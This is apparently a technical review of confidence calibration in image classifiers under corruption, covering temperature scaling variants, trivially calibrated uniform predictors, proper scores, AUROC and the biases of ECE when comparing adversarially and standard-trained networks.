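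| DenseNet-121 | 21.3% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 40.8% | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 41.1% | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 37.8% | 7.7% | 5.1% |

On ImageNet-C, one temperature cut the ECE of the two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, by 11 to 12 points. No network in Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C comparison improved by more than 5.4 points, probably because the ImageNet-C temperatures were fitted on corrupted images. Guo, Tao and colleagues say they fitted on 50 images from each ImageNet-related dataset and tested on the rest. They also warn that their own method may do worse where no images from the new setting are available. Their results on sketches of the ImageNet classes also support this explanation. One temperature cut a ResNet-50's ECE there from 22.3% to 2.1%, which means it lowered the network's mean confidence by roughly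 20 points. A temperature that large would have lowered confidence far too much on ordinary photographs, where the same network's ECE was only 3.7% before scaling.

If that reading is right, a single temperature works well enough for the two convolutional networks, provided it is fitted on the right images. For the transformers, even a temperature fitted on corrupted images left between 48% and 66% of the error, so their miscalibration must vary from image to image in a way that no single temperature can fix.

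### When the refit makes calibration worse

If the temperature fitted on clean images is above 1 but too low for corrupted images, it still helps because it reduces overconfidence, though not by enough. When the network is underconfident on clean images, the best temperature for them is below 1, so refitting raises every confidence, including those on corrupted images.

Refitting the temperature on clean images can improve or worsen calibration on corrupted images, depending on how much underconfidence survives the corruption. Suppose a network is 10 points underconfident on clean images and 2 points underconfident on foggy ones, with all its bins erring in the same direction. If the refit raises mean confidence by 10 points on clean images and 9 on foggy ones, the network becomes 7 points overconfident in fog, and its ECE there rises from 2% to 7%. If the network had been 8 points underconfident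 in fog, the same refit would have cut its ECE from 8% to 1%. In general, the refit increases the error when it raises mean confidence on the corrupted images by more than twice the underconfidence that was there before the refit.

The results on ImageNet-100-C look like a case of this:

| Training | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 12.4% | 10.9% |
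| ℓ2 attacks | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| RLAT | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| Fast PAT | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| AugMix and RLAT | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| AugMix with the JSD term | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| AugMix with the JSD term and RLAT | 1.8% | 2.1% |

On ImageNet-100-C, refitting the temperature changes the ranking of the methods, although Kireev and colleagues summarise their results by saying that the refit substantially improves calibration and leaves the ranking unchanged. Fast PAT's ECE is lower than the standard network's before the refit and twice as high after it. The ℓ2 network goes from 0.6 points better than the standard network to 0.1 points worse, although both differences are small enough to be chance. The ℓ∞ network goes from 2.4 points worse to 4.5 points worse. Of the purely adversarial methods in the table, only RLAT is still better than the standard network after the refit, by one point.

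The temperatures for these networks aren't reported, but Fast PAT's was probably below 1. A temperature above 1 would have lowered its confidence, which raises ECE only if the network was already underconfident on the corrupted images. But a fitted temperature above 1 means the network was overconfident on clean images, and corruption normally makes overconfidence worse. A temperature below 1 would explain the higher ECE without corruption having to turn overconfidence into clear underconfidence. The same argument applies to the three AugMix networks that got worse, but their changes are smaller, and two of them (0.6 and 0.3 points) may be noise.

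The accuracy-loss explanation from CIFAR-10-C also fails on ImageNet-100-C. Corruption lowered the standard network's accuracy by 39.1 points, far more than on CIFAR-10-C, yet its rescaled ECE is only 6.4%, or 0.16 points of ECE per point of accuracy lost. Fast PAT lost less accuracy, 26.3 points, but has 0.48 points of ECE per point lost. Fast PAT is a larger network that other researchers trained, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it still shows that a smaller loss of accuracy does not guarantee a lower ECE after the refit.

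A clean refit is riskiest for networks trained at the standard radii, since most of the ℓ∞ networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had a best temperature below 1. In the one-feature illustration, the refit raises the adversarially trained classifier's ECE from 0 to 9.9% when the variance doubles. On CIFAR-10-C, this harm doesn't seem to outweigh the other effects of a large radius, because the rescaled ECE tended to fall as the ℓ∞ radius grew. Even so, the refit could have raised the ECE of some large-radius networks above its unscaled value.

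### A separate temperature for each image

One response to these problems is to stop using a single temperature for every image. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) point out that the temperature is usually above 1, which lowers the confidence of both correct and incorrect predictions. Correct predictions that already had modest confidence become more underconfident, and incorrect ones may still be overconfident.

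Under log loss, the ideal temperature T for a single image depends on whether the prediction is right. If it is right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero and confidence approaches 100%. If it is wrong, no temperature can change the predicted class, so the best choice is a large T that flattens the probabilities. A program that chooses a temperature for each image is therefore in effect guessing whether the classifier got that image right. Joy and colleagues train such a program on the network's internal features. It first estimates how typical the image is of each class, and a small neural network then turns those estimates into a temperature.

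They fit it on held-out images because a classifier gets nearly every training image right by the end of training. A temperature learned alongside the classifier's parameters would therefore be fitted to almost no mistakes and would keep falling. They report a lower ECE than with one temperature, on both ordinary and shifted test images.

*Temperatures from ranks.* A simpler method needs only two parameters. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, rank each prediction's confidence against those on a set of clean calibration images. The rank q runs from 0 for the least confident to 1 for the most confident, and the temperature is

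T(x) = a · (1 − q(x)) + b, with a and b both positive

With a = 1 and b = 1, say, an image more confident than all the calibration images gets a temperature of 1, an image in the middle gets 1.5, and one at the bottom gets 2. The fit chooses a and b by log loss on the clean images. Chakraborty and colleagues then apply them unchanged to CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100. Their ECEs for a ViT-B/16 are averages over the corruption types:

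| Severity | No scaling | One temperature | Temperature by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 10.8% | 9.4% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 15.7% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 16.8% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 22.6% | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 23.6% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 33.0% | 29.3% | 9.9% |

A single temperature removes only about a tenth of the calibration error at every corruption severity. It also leaves an ECE of 9.4% on clean images, because the network's miscalibration is too uneven for one temperature to correct even without corruption. Chakraborty and colleagues found the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy among the least confident predictions, which is where their formula applies the highest temperatures.

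They attribute the method's success under corruption to stable ranks, because corruption may shrink or stretch all the confidences but mostly keeps their order. That does not quite fit the formula, which ranks a corrupted image against *clean* ones. If fog lowers an image's confidence, the image drops in the clean ranking and its temperature goes up, which lowers its confidence further. This probably helps because corrupted images lose too little confidence on their own. The formula does not correct images on which the network is just as confident but now wrong, which may be why the ECE still reaches 9.9% at severity 5.

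A more flexible formula did not improve calibration. Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the straight line with one that bends at several ranks. With ten segments, the ECE was almost the same on clean images (2.25%, against 2.26% for the straight line) but slightly higher at severity 5 (10.6% against 9.9%). The differences are small, but the ECE at severity 5 rose steadily as they added segments, which is consistent with the extra parameters fitting peculiarities of the clean images.

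*Temperatures from margins.* Guo, Tao and colleagues base the temperature on the logit gap m, the difference between the largest logit and the second largest. They show that this one number narrows down the temperature an image needs. Suppose the aim is to give the predicted class a probability of p. Then T must satisfy

sum over the other classes of exp(−gap to the top logit / T) = (1 − p) / p

The runner-up contributes exp(−m/T), and no other class contributes more. With K classes, the sum therefore lies between exp(−m/T) and (K − 1) · exp(−m/T). Solving for T when p is above one half gives

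m / ln[(K − 1) · p / (1 − p)] ≤ T ≤ m / ln[p / (1 − p)]

With ten classes, a gap of 4 between the top two logits and a target confidence of 0.8, the temperature T must be between 1.1 and 2.9. The top logit alone would allow any positive T, because adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities. With two classes, the gap determines T exactly.

A network with 49 parameters maps the gap to a temperature. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, this cut the ECE of all five networks to between 0.6% and 1.2%. The improvement over a single temperature was greatest for the transformers, with the ECE of ViT-B/16 falling from 5.2% to 1.1%. If the fit used corrupted images, these figures aren't comparable with the results on CIFAR-100-C, because calibration is much easier for a user who knows what damage to expect and has 50 labelled examples of it than for one who has only clean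 images.

Access to images from each new kind of corruption doesn't by itself guarantee better calibration. In the CIFAR-100-C comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues included an older method that uses such images. Its ECE was 5.4% at severity 1 and 15.6% at severity 5, worse than ranking against clean images at every severity level.

Both recent papers test networks trained with the usual log loss and with losses meant to curb overconfidence, such as label smoothing and the Brier score, but neither lists any adversarially trained networks. It is therefore unclear how the rank formula would handle a network that is underconfident on clean images. The formula's parameter b can be below 1, so it can raise the confidence of highly ranked predictions, and a corrupted image that falls in the ranking would get a higher temperature. In principle, this protects against the harm a single T below 1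 can do. But the formula always gives the least confident predictions the highest temperatures, and a network trained at 8/255 may be underconfident on those same predictions.

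## Why does a classifier that predicts every class equally score perfectly?

Kireev and colleagues expected ECE to fall as the training radius grew, reasoning that a classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated. They are right about that classifier, and the proof takes a few lines.

Take a test set with K classes and the same number of images in each. The uniform predictor gives each class probability 1/K on every image, so its confidence is always 1/K and all n predictions land in one bin. Every class ties for first place, so the program needs a rule for choosing the predicted class, such as taking the first one on the list. Whichever class the rule picks, exactly 1/K of the images belong to it, and accuracy is 1/K. Then:

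ECE = (n/n) · |1/K − 1/K| = 0

On CIFAR-10, the uniform predictor might label all 10,000 test images as aeroplanes with 10% confidence, and it would be correct on 1,000 of them. If it instead broke the tie at random for each image, its accuracy would typically differ from 10% by about 0.3 percentage points, and its ECE would be about 0.3 points.

Corrupting the images does not change the uniform predictor's score. Noise, fog and blur alter the pixels but not the labels, and the predictor's output does not depend on the pixels. Each of the 75 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set still has 1,000 images per class, so the ECE is 0 at every severity and on average.

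Kireev and colleagues point out the same weakness in the relative mean corruption error. This score measures how much a classifier's error rate rises from clean to corrupted images, divided by the rise for AlexNet, an older network. A constant classifier gets a perfect 0 because its error rate never rises.

The uniform predictor also satisfies canonical calibration, a stricter definition which requires that, among all images given the same probability vector, the fraction belonging to each class equals that class's probability. The uniform predictor assigns probability 1/K to each of the K classes for every image, and 1/K of the images belong to each class, so the fractions match the probabilities.

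A classifier with slightly more information can also score perfectly. Suppose it can separate the six animal classes of CIFAR-10 from the four vehicle classes but can't distinguish between classes within either group. It gives each animal class a probability of 1/6 when the image shows an animal, and each vehicle class 1/4 when it shows a vehicle. Its accuracy is 20% and its ECE is 0, because calibration only requires the probabilities to be right for the distinctions that the classifier makes. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) notes that calibrated probabilities may not be enough for making decisions when they are too uniform. For example, a medical test that gave every patient the overall frequency of a disease would be calibrated, but a doctor could not use it to choose whom to treat.

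### Unequal class frequencies

The uniform predictor's perfect score depends on the classes being equally common. Suppose half the images in a ten-class test set belong to one class and the other nine classes share the rest equally. Confidence is still 0.1. If ties go to the common class, accuracy is 0.5 and ECE is 0.4. If they go to any other class, accuracy is about 0.056 and ECE is about 0.044. Reordering the class list can therefore change the ECE by a factor of nine.

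A predictor that outputs the class frequencies for every image is always calibrated. Here it gives 0.5 to the common class and about 0.056 to each of the others, so its confidence and accuracy are both 0.5. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) describes it as one of two extreme examples of canonical calibration. The other is a predictor that outputs the true class probabilities for each image. When all classes are equally common, the class-frequency predictor gives every class the same probability.

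The predicted class frequencies must match those of the test set. If the common class made up only 20% of the test images, the same predictor would have a confidence of 0.5, an accuracy of 0.2 and an ECE of 0.3. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because it reuses the labels of a balanced test set.

### Flattening a trained classifier

A very high temperature also pushes every probability towards 1/K, but it has nearly the opposite effect on ECE, because it leaves the predicted classes and the accuracy unchanged. As T grows, the ECE of an accurate classifier approaches

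accuracy − 1/K

The ℓ∞ network that Kireev and colleagues trained at 1/255 shows the size of the difference on CIFAR-10-C:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network as trained | 82.7% | up to 93.5% | 10.8% |
| Same network at a very high temperature | 82.7% | about 10% | about 73% |
| Uniform predictor | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The last two classifiers output almost identical probabilities. A difference in the seventh decimal place decides which class has the highest probability, and ECE depends on whether that class is correct. A tiny change in a classifier's outputs can therefore change ECE sharply, a discontinuity that Chidambaram and Ge mention as a known defect.

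In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) flattened a real classifier in this way, a language model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Its accuracy stayed at 88.96% while its mean confidence fell to 50.00007%, so its ECE is about 39%. Among image classifiers, the leaderboard network with hypersphere embedding comes close to the limit without deliberate flattening, with an ECE of 70%.

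### Does uniformity explain the trend with radius?

Adversarial training with a large enough radius would produce a uniform predictor. If an attack could make any image look like any other class, the safest output would be equal probabilities for every class. The one-feature classifier reaches this point once ε exceeds μ. Kireev and colleagues' explanation would also account for both of their ECE curves, with and without temperature scaling, because a uniform predictor has equal logits, so changing the temperature doesn't change its probabilities.

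But their networks are far from predicting uniformly. The 8/255 ℓ∞ network labels 73.8% of CIFAR-10-C correctly, compared with 10% for a uniform predictor. If its mean confidence were also near 10%, its ECE would be at least 63%. If its ECE is no higher than the 1/255 network's 10.8%, as the falling trend suggests, its mean confidence is at least 63.0%.

Larger radii do not bring accuracy close to 10% either. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) gives accuracy by corruption type for ResNet-18 networks trained at radii from 1/255 to 12/255. On Gaussian noise, accuracy was 51.33% for the standard network, peaked at 84.59% at a radius of 3/255, and was 73.2% at 12/255. Accuracy on shot noise followed a similar pattern, with 60.0% for the standard network and 73.82% at 12/255.

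Confidence at 8/255 is also far above 10% on clean images. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) measured the signed gap between accuracy and confidence for 15 networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and found 14 underconfident. (The paper's formula has the opposite sign from its text, but the text must be right, since a network with 86% accuracy and a reported gap of 39 points can't be overconfident by that much.) A ResNet-50 with ordinary adversarial training had 87.03% accuracy and a 9-point gap, so its mean confidence was about 78%. The least confident of the 15, a ResNet-18, had a mean confidence of about 47%.

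Ledda and colleagues also derive how adversarial training lowers confidence when there are two classes. Let z be the true probability of the first class for some image, and let β be the amount by which an attack can move the network's predicted probability. Minimising the loss under attack gives a predicted probability of

α = z − β(2z − 1), or equivalently α − ½ = (1 − 2β)(z − ½)

Adversarial training multiplies the output's distance from one half by 1 − 2β. With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the network outputs 0.82 instead of 0.9. At β = 0.5, the output becomes uniform. Below that, the effect is like raising the network's temperature, which lowers its confidence without changing the predicted classes. The derivation assumes unlimited data, equally strong attacks on both classes and training that reaches an equilibrium, so it is a guide to the direction of the effect but not to its size in a ten-class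 network.

Confidence falling towards accuracy better explains the ECE trend at large radii. The standard network was about 16.6 points overconfident on CIFAR-10-C, so its confidence could fall a long way before it became underconfident. Corruption also tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, as it did in the networks that Hekler and colleagues tested, so a network that is underconfident on clean images can be close to calibrated on corrupted ones.

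This is an inference, because Kireev and colleagues did not publish mean confidences, but two other results support it. First, ECE still tended to fall as the radius grew when the networks were temperature scaled. Temperature scaling undoes most of the general loss of confidence, so a drift towards uniform outputs can't be the whole cause. Second, Grabinski and colleagues found that the confidence of adversarially trained networks separated correct from wrong predictions on corrupted images about as well as that of standard networks. A uniform predictor's confidence can't do this because it is the same for every image.

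A plot of accuracy and mean confidence on CIFAR-10-C against the training radius would show whether the networks are becoming uniform predictors or their confidence is falling towards their accuracy. If they are becoming uniform predictors, both lines should fall towards 10%. If confidence is falling towards accuracy, the confidence line should start above the accuracy line and approach it while both stay far above 10%. If the lines cross, ECE should rise again at larger radii as underconfidence grows. The plot would need separate lines for each severity, because the lines should cross at a smaller radius for mild corruptions than for severe ones. Kireev and colleagues trained networks at radii up to 16/255, so only the mean confidences are missing.

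### Training for uniform outputs on unrelated images

For some images, a uniform output is the right answer. A ten-class network that receives a picture of none of its classes should not favour any of them. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, trained networks to behave this way. Their method, RATIO, adds a second term to the adversarial training objective:

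[average loss on attacked training images] + λ · [average loss on attacked unrelated images, with 1/K as the target for every class]

For CIFAR-10, the unrelated images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs, and each training batch contained 128 CIFAR-10 images and 128 unrelated ones. The attack changes each unrelated image, within an ℓ2 radius of 1, to make the output as far from uniform as possible.

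Augustin and colleagues then computed ECE in two ways, both without temperature scaling. One used the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The other used a mixture in which half the images were unrelated and had randomly chosen labels. The uniform predictor's scores follow from the proof above:

| Classifier | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1.1% | 24.2% |
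| RATIO, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | 20.0% | 6.6% |
| Uniform predictor | 0% | about 0% |

RATIO's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 93.5%, so overconfidence can account for at most 6.5 points of its 20.0% ECE, and the rest is underconfidence. On the mixture, its low confidence is much closer to its accuracy, because no classifier can beat 10% accuracy on randomly labelled images except by luck. The ordinary adversarially trained network remains confident on those images. If it is overconfident throughout, an ECE of 24.2% implies a mean confidence of just under 60% on the unrelated half of the mixture.

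Augustin and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to the half-and-half training mixture. Suppose an image looks as if it could have come from either source, and let q be the probability that it came from CIFAR-10. If its class is obvious, the correct probability for that class on the mixture is

q + (1 − q)/10

For q = 0.5 this is 0.55. A network that learns this value is calibrated on the mixture but badly underconfident on CIFAR-10 images alone, where q is 1. As expected, the effect was weaker when the two sources were easy to tell apart. On a small validation set for SVHN, whose photographs of house numbers look little like the unrelated images, RATIO's ECE was only 1.2% before temperature scaling. On the corresponding set for CIFAR-10 it was 26.1%.

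Temperature scaling corrects most of this underconfidence. The best temperature on the CIFAR-10 validation set was 0.43, which raises every confidence, and the ECE on the test images was then 2.7%. RATIO was still less confident than the network adversarially trained at radius 0.5 on several other sets of unrelated images, with a mean confidence of 33.9% against 55.8%. It had learned to lower its confidence selectively, which neither a high temperature nor a uniform predictor can do.

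A related method did sometimes produce nearly uniform outputs everywhere. It trains on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and applies attacks only to the unrelated images. With a ResNet-50, Augustin and colleagues repeatedly got a mean confidence close to 10% on the CIFAR-10 test images, so they switched to a smaller network. Mean confidence alone doesn't determine the ECE, which would have been close to 0 if the failed network's accuracy had also dropped to 10%, but about 80% if it had still labelled 90% of the images correctly.

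## Which measurements separate useful calibration from trivial calibration?

Accuracy is enough to identify a uniform predictor, which labels only 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Chidambaram and Ge built a classifier whose calibration is trivial but whose accuracy does not reveal this. They measured the accuracy of a vision transformer, the most downloaded one in a popular library of pretrained networks, on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. On the other 40,000 images, they kept its predicted classes but replaced every confidence with the measured accuracy and divided the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes. They call this mean replacement recalibration.

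| Version of the network | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.447 | 0.275 |

Mean replacement is the best of the three by accuracy and ECE. Its ECE is 0.18% rather than zero only because accuracy differed slightly between the two sets of images. Two other calibration measures, one using bins with equal numbers of images and one that smooths over confidence instead of binning, also gave 0.18%.

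Log loss more than doubles, and simple arithmetic reproduces the figure. When the network is right, the correct class has a probability of about 0.851, for a loss of 0.161. When it is wrong, the correct class has 0.149/999, or about 0.00015, for a loss of 8.81. The average is

0.851 × 0.161 + 0.149 × 8.81 ≈ 1.447

The 15% of images the network misclassifies contribute nine-tenths of this. After temperature scaling, the loss on those images averages at most 0.568/0.149, or 3.8, so the network must have been giving the correct class a probability far above 0.00015 even when it ranked another class first. Mean replacement discards that information about the correct class.

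### The same trick on corrupted images

Mean replacement works because accuracy on one set of clean images predicts accuracy on another, which is no longer true once the test images are corrupted. A constant confidence equal to clean accuracy has an ECE equal to the accuracy lost to corruption, provided that every corrupted test set is harder than the clean one. The results of Kireev and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C therefore allow a comparison with this constant:

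| Training | ECE as trained | ECE with T fitted on clean images | ECE of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.6% | 11.3% | 20.5% |
| ℓ∞ attacks, ε = 1/255 | 10.8% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| ℓ2 attacks, ε = 0.1 | 10.5% | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| RLAT | 9.9% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

As trained, the three adversarially trained networks have lower ECEs than the standard network, but they are slightly worse calibrated than a constant baseline that ignores the image and always reports clean accuracy as its confidence. Only after temperature scaling are their ECEs lower than the baseline's, by about four points. On ImageNet-100-C, the baseline does poorly for the standard network, with an ECE of 39.1%, compared with 10.0% for the network's own confidences as trained.

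### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a predicted probability vector given the true class. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, call a rule proper if no prediction has a better expected score than the true class probabilities, and strictly proper if every other prediction has a worse one. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted vector and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and it ranges from 0 to 2. ECE is not a scoring rule because it isn't defined for a single image.

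Suppose the true probabilities for an image are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A classifier that outputs exactly these has an expected Brier score of 0.46. If it outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) instead, the expected score is 0.525. For an output q and true probabilities c, the expected score is

Σₖ (qₖ − cₖ)² + (1 − Σₖ cₖ²)

The same formula splits the Brier score of a whole test set if we group the images that receive the same vector q, let c be the class frequencies in each group, and average over the groups. The first term is the calibration error, which is zero when the outputs match the frequencies. The second, the refinement error, depends on which images the classifier groups together, not on the probabilities it assigns to each group. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) interprets calibration error as the loss that the best possible post-processing would remove and refinement error as the loss that would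 remain.

The uniform predictor puts all images in one group. With ten balanced classes, its calibration error is 0 and its refinement error is 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.90, so its Brier score is 0.90. Its log loss is ln 10, about 2.30. The classifier that only separates animals from vehicles also has an ECE of 0, but its Brier score is 0.80 and its log loss is 1.63. Both are lower because it distinguishes the two groups. Chidambaram and Ge prove that no fully calibrated classifier scores worse than one that always outputs the class frequencies, so 0.90 is the worst Brier score a calibrated ten-class classifier can have on balanced data.

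Temperature scaling doesn't change refinement. For a fixed T, different probability vectors stay different, so the groups stay the same. Gruber and Buettner point out that any change in a proper score under such a one-to-one method comes entirely from a change in calibration error. The 0.008 drop in the vision transformer's Brier score under temperature scaling is therefore all due to better calibration.

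Calibration also accounts for only 3% of the score. Most of a Brier score or log loss reflects how well the network recognises images, so a network that is eight points more accurate on CIFAR-10-C would probably score better on both even if its confidences were worse calibrated. Proper scores expose trivial calibration, but they can't replace a calibration measure.

Log loss is infinite if a classifier gives the true class a probability of zero even once. In the vision transformer experiment, this happened with two other recalibration methods, histogram binning and isotonic regression. The Brier score is misleading when researchers compute it from the confidence alone, as the squared difference from 1 for a correct prediction and from 0 for a wrong one. A ten-class classifier that always picks a wrong class with a confidence just above 0.1 gets a shortened score of about 0.01, better than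 the uniform predictor's 0.09. The full Brier score is about 0.90 for both.

### Ranking correct predictions above wrong ones

Another way to detect constant confidence is to check whether confidence is higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1. Mean replacement and the uniform predictor both score 0.5, because every comparison is a tie.

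Consider again 100 predictions, 60 at confidence 0.95 with 51 correct and 40 at 0.65 with 24 correct. There are 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction. In 816 of them the correct one is more confident, and 843 are ties:

AUROC = (816 + 843/2) / 1,875 = 0.66

Lowering the two confidences to 0.85 and 0.60 would bring ECE to zero and leave AUROC at 0.66. Replacing both with 0.75 would also bring ECE to zero, but AUROC would fall to 0.5.

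*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) measures refinement by this area and reports that common calibration methods often lower it. On an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100, label smoothing cut ECE from 21.7% to 9.2% but also lowered the area from 94.0% to 92.1%. Those areas look high for networks that label fewer than half the images correctly, so the paper may calculate the area differently from the definition above.

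With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how images rank by confidence, though usually not by much. Suppose one image's top logit leads the other two by 1 and 10, and another image's top logit leads both others by 1.5. At T = 1 the first image has the higher confidence (0.73 against 0.69), and at T = 0.5 the second does (0.91 against 0.88). Researchers should therefore measure AUROC at the temperature they intend to use.

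AUROC is a poor way to compare two different networks because each makes its own set of errors. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) makes this objection and adds that AUROC can approach 100% when errors are rare. Lower accuracy can also raise AUROC. Suppose a second classifier makes the same 100 predictions as the first, except that the 24 the first got right at 0.65 confidence are now wrong, at 0.30 confidence. Accuracy falls from 75% to 51%, but AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.91.

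This matters for adversarial training at large radii, which lowers both accuracy and confidence. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues for judging accuracy and confidence ranking in a single score. One such score is the average error rate among the remaining predictions as the least confident ones are rejected step by step. In the example, both classifiers have an error rate of 15% on their 60 most confident predictions, and from there on the second always has a higher error rate.

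### The ranking results on corrupted images

Grabinski and colleagues provide the main evidence on how well adversarially trained networks rank their own predictions. They averaged the ROC curves of their leaderboard networks and of the standard partners on clean, attacked and corrupted images. In their results section, they write that the adversarially trained networks can better predict whether they are right on common corruptions. But in their discussion section, they write that both kinds of network detect errors equally well on clean images, common corruptions and one type of unseen attack.

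An appendix to the paper by Grabinski and colleagues explains part of the disagreement. Across the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the confidence of adversarially trained networks tends to rank correct predictions above incorrect ones more reliably, but it does worse on fog, brightness, contrast and saturation, which all change an image's colours. Kireev and colleagues also saw accuracy fall on fog and contrast. The appendix covers only severity 4, because Grabinski and colleagues say the other severities follow the same pattern, and it shows ROC curves without reporting the areas under them. The paper also describes better ROC curves as better calibration, although a network can have either without the other.

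They do publish some areas for clean CIFAR-10 images, and standard training did better on these. A PreAct ResNet-18 scored 0.896 with standard training, while two adversarially trained versions scored 0.890 and 0.852. A WideResNet-28-10 scored 0.933 with standard training and 0.897 and 0.885 with adversarial training.

Adversarially trained networks seem to be slightly better calibrated than standard networks on corrupted images on average, but worse calibrated on corruptions that alter colour. This comparison is uncertain because the two kinds of network make different errors. The adversarially trained networks were also trained for a leaderboard radius of 8/255, so the results provide little evidence about radii near 1/255, which give the best accuracy on corrupted images.

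The AUROC computed on all corrupted images together can differ greatly from the average of the AUROCs computed for each corruption. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a score that separates correct from wrong predictions perfectly within every group of images but also orders the groups in a way unrelated to errors. With 15 equally common groups and half the predictions wrong in each, the AUROC is 1 within every group but 0.533 on the pooled images.

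They also tested real scores on ImageNet-C, comparing ways to derive a confidence from one fixed ResNet-50. With the 15 corruption types as groups, 14 comparisons had a winner that was ahead on every type in the first half of the data. On the second half, they could certify 10 of those winners for every possible mix of corruptions. Three comparisons stayed unresolved, and one reversed by at least 0.05 under some mix. Such reversals seem uncommon, but a ranking on ImageNet-C's equal mix may not hold for a camera that mostly records foggy scenes.

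### How ECE itself can mislead

Binning makes ECE too low because opposite errors within a bin cancel. Sampling error in each bin's accuracy makes it too high, because ECE adds up absolute gaps, so gaps caused by chance never count as negative. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes both biases. Using more bins reduces the first and increases the second. For a squared version of ECE, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the sampling bias becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of test images.

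A rough formula gives the size of the sampling error. If a perfectly calibrated classifier spreads n predictions evenly over M bins, and accuracy in the bins is around a, its expected ECE is about

0.8 × √(a(1 − a)) × √(M/n)

With a = 0.8 and 15 bins, this is 1.2% for the 10,000 images of a CIFAR-10-C test set, 1.7% for the 5,000 images of an ImageNet-100-C test set and 3.9% for 1,000 images. It is usually lower for real networks, because most of their predictions fall in the top bin, where the accuracy varies least by chance.

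Gruber and Buettner found in simulations that the bias in estimated ECE is worst for well-calibrated networks. It hardly changes an ECE of 10%, because chance shrinks a large gap between confidence and accuracy about as often as it widens it. The lowest ECE that Kireev and colleagues report on ImageNet-100-C, 1.8%, could be partly sampling error, and so could small differences between the best methods.

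*V-ECE* describes an estimator that avoids much of this. To measure the absolute gap, it requires only the direction of the miscalibration at each output (overconfident or underconfident), not its size. Mistakes about the direction matter little where the network is nearly calibrated, because the error each one adds is proportional to the gap at that output.

Grabinski and colleagues warn that ECE is hard to interpret below 50% accuracy, because a network that is usually wrong can have a low ECE even if it is more confident in its wrong predictions than in its correct ones. For example, suppose a network makes 100 predictions, 23 correct at a confidence of 0.21 and 77 wrong at 0.236. All of them fall in one bin, where accuracy and mean confidence are both about 23%, so ECE is almost zero. AUROC is zero, the worst possible value, because every wrong prediction has higher confidence than every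 correct one.

The same thing can happen inside a bin at any accuracy, so 50% is not a mathematical boundary. But the warning applies to every average that Kireev and colleagues report for standard and ℓp adversarial training on ImageNet-100-C, because all three networks were below 50% accuracy there.

### A protocol for comparing the two kinds of training

A comparison on corrupted images could avoid most of these problems with the following steps.

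1. Train standard and adversarial networks with the same architecture, data and recipe, and repeat each with several random seeds. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained networks with several standard baselines, one of them matched by architecture. The average deficit against the best standard network ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 points across four leaderboard tracks, which shows how much a comparison with an unmatched network can mix in. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) uses five matched seeds per result, a reasonable minimum given that ECE can differ by three points between runs of the same recipe.

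2. Include small radii and the leaderboard radius. Choose the best radius on images that play no part in the final test, such as the four extra corruption types.

3. Fit T by log loss on clean images that the test does not use. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023), which includes adversarial training in its comparisons, sets aside 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR training images for validation and splits the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in half. With the ImageNet split, the corrupted copies of the images used to fit T must also stay out of the test.

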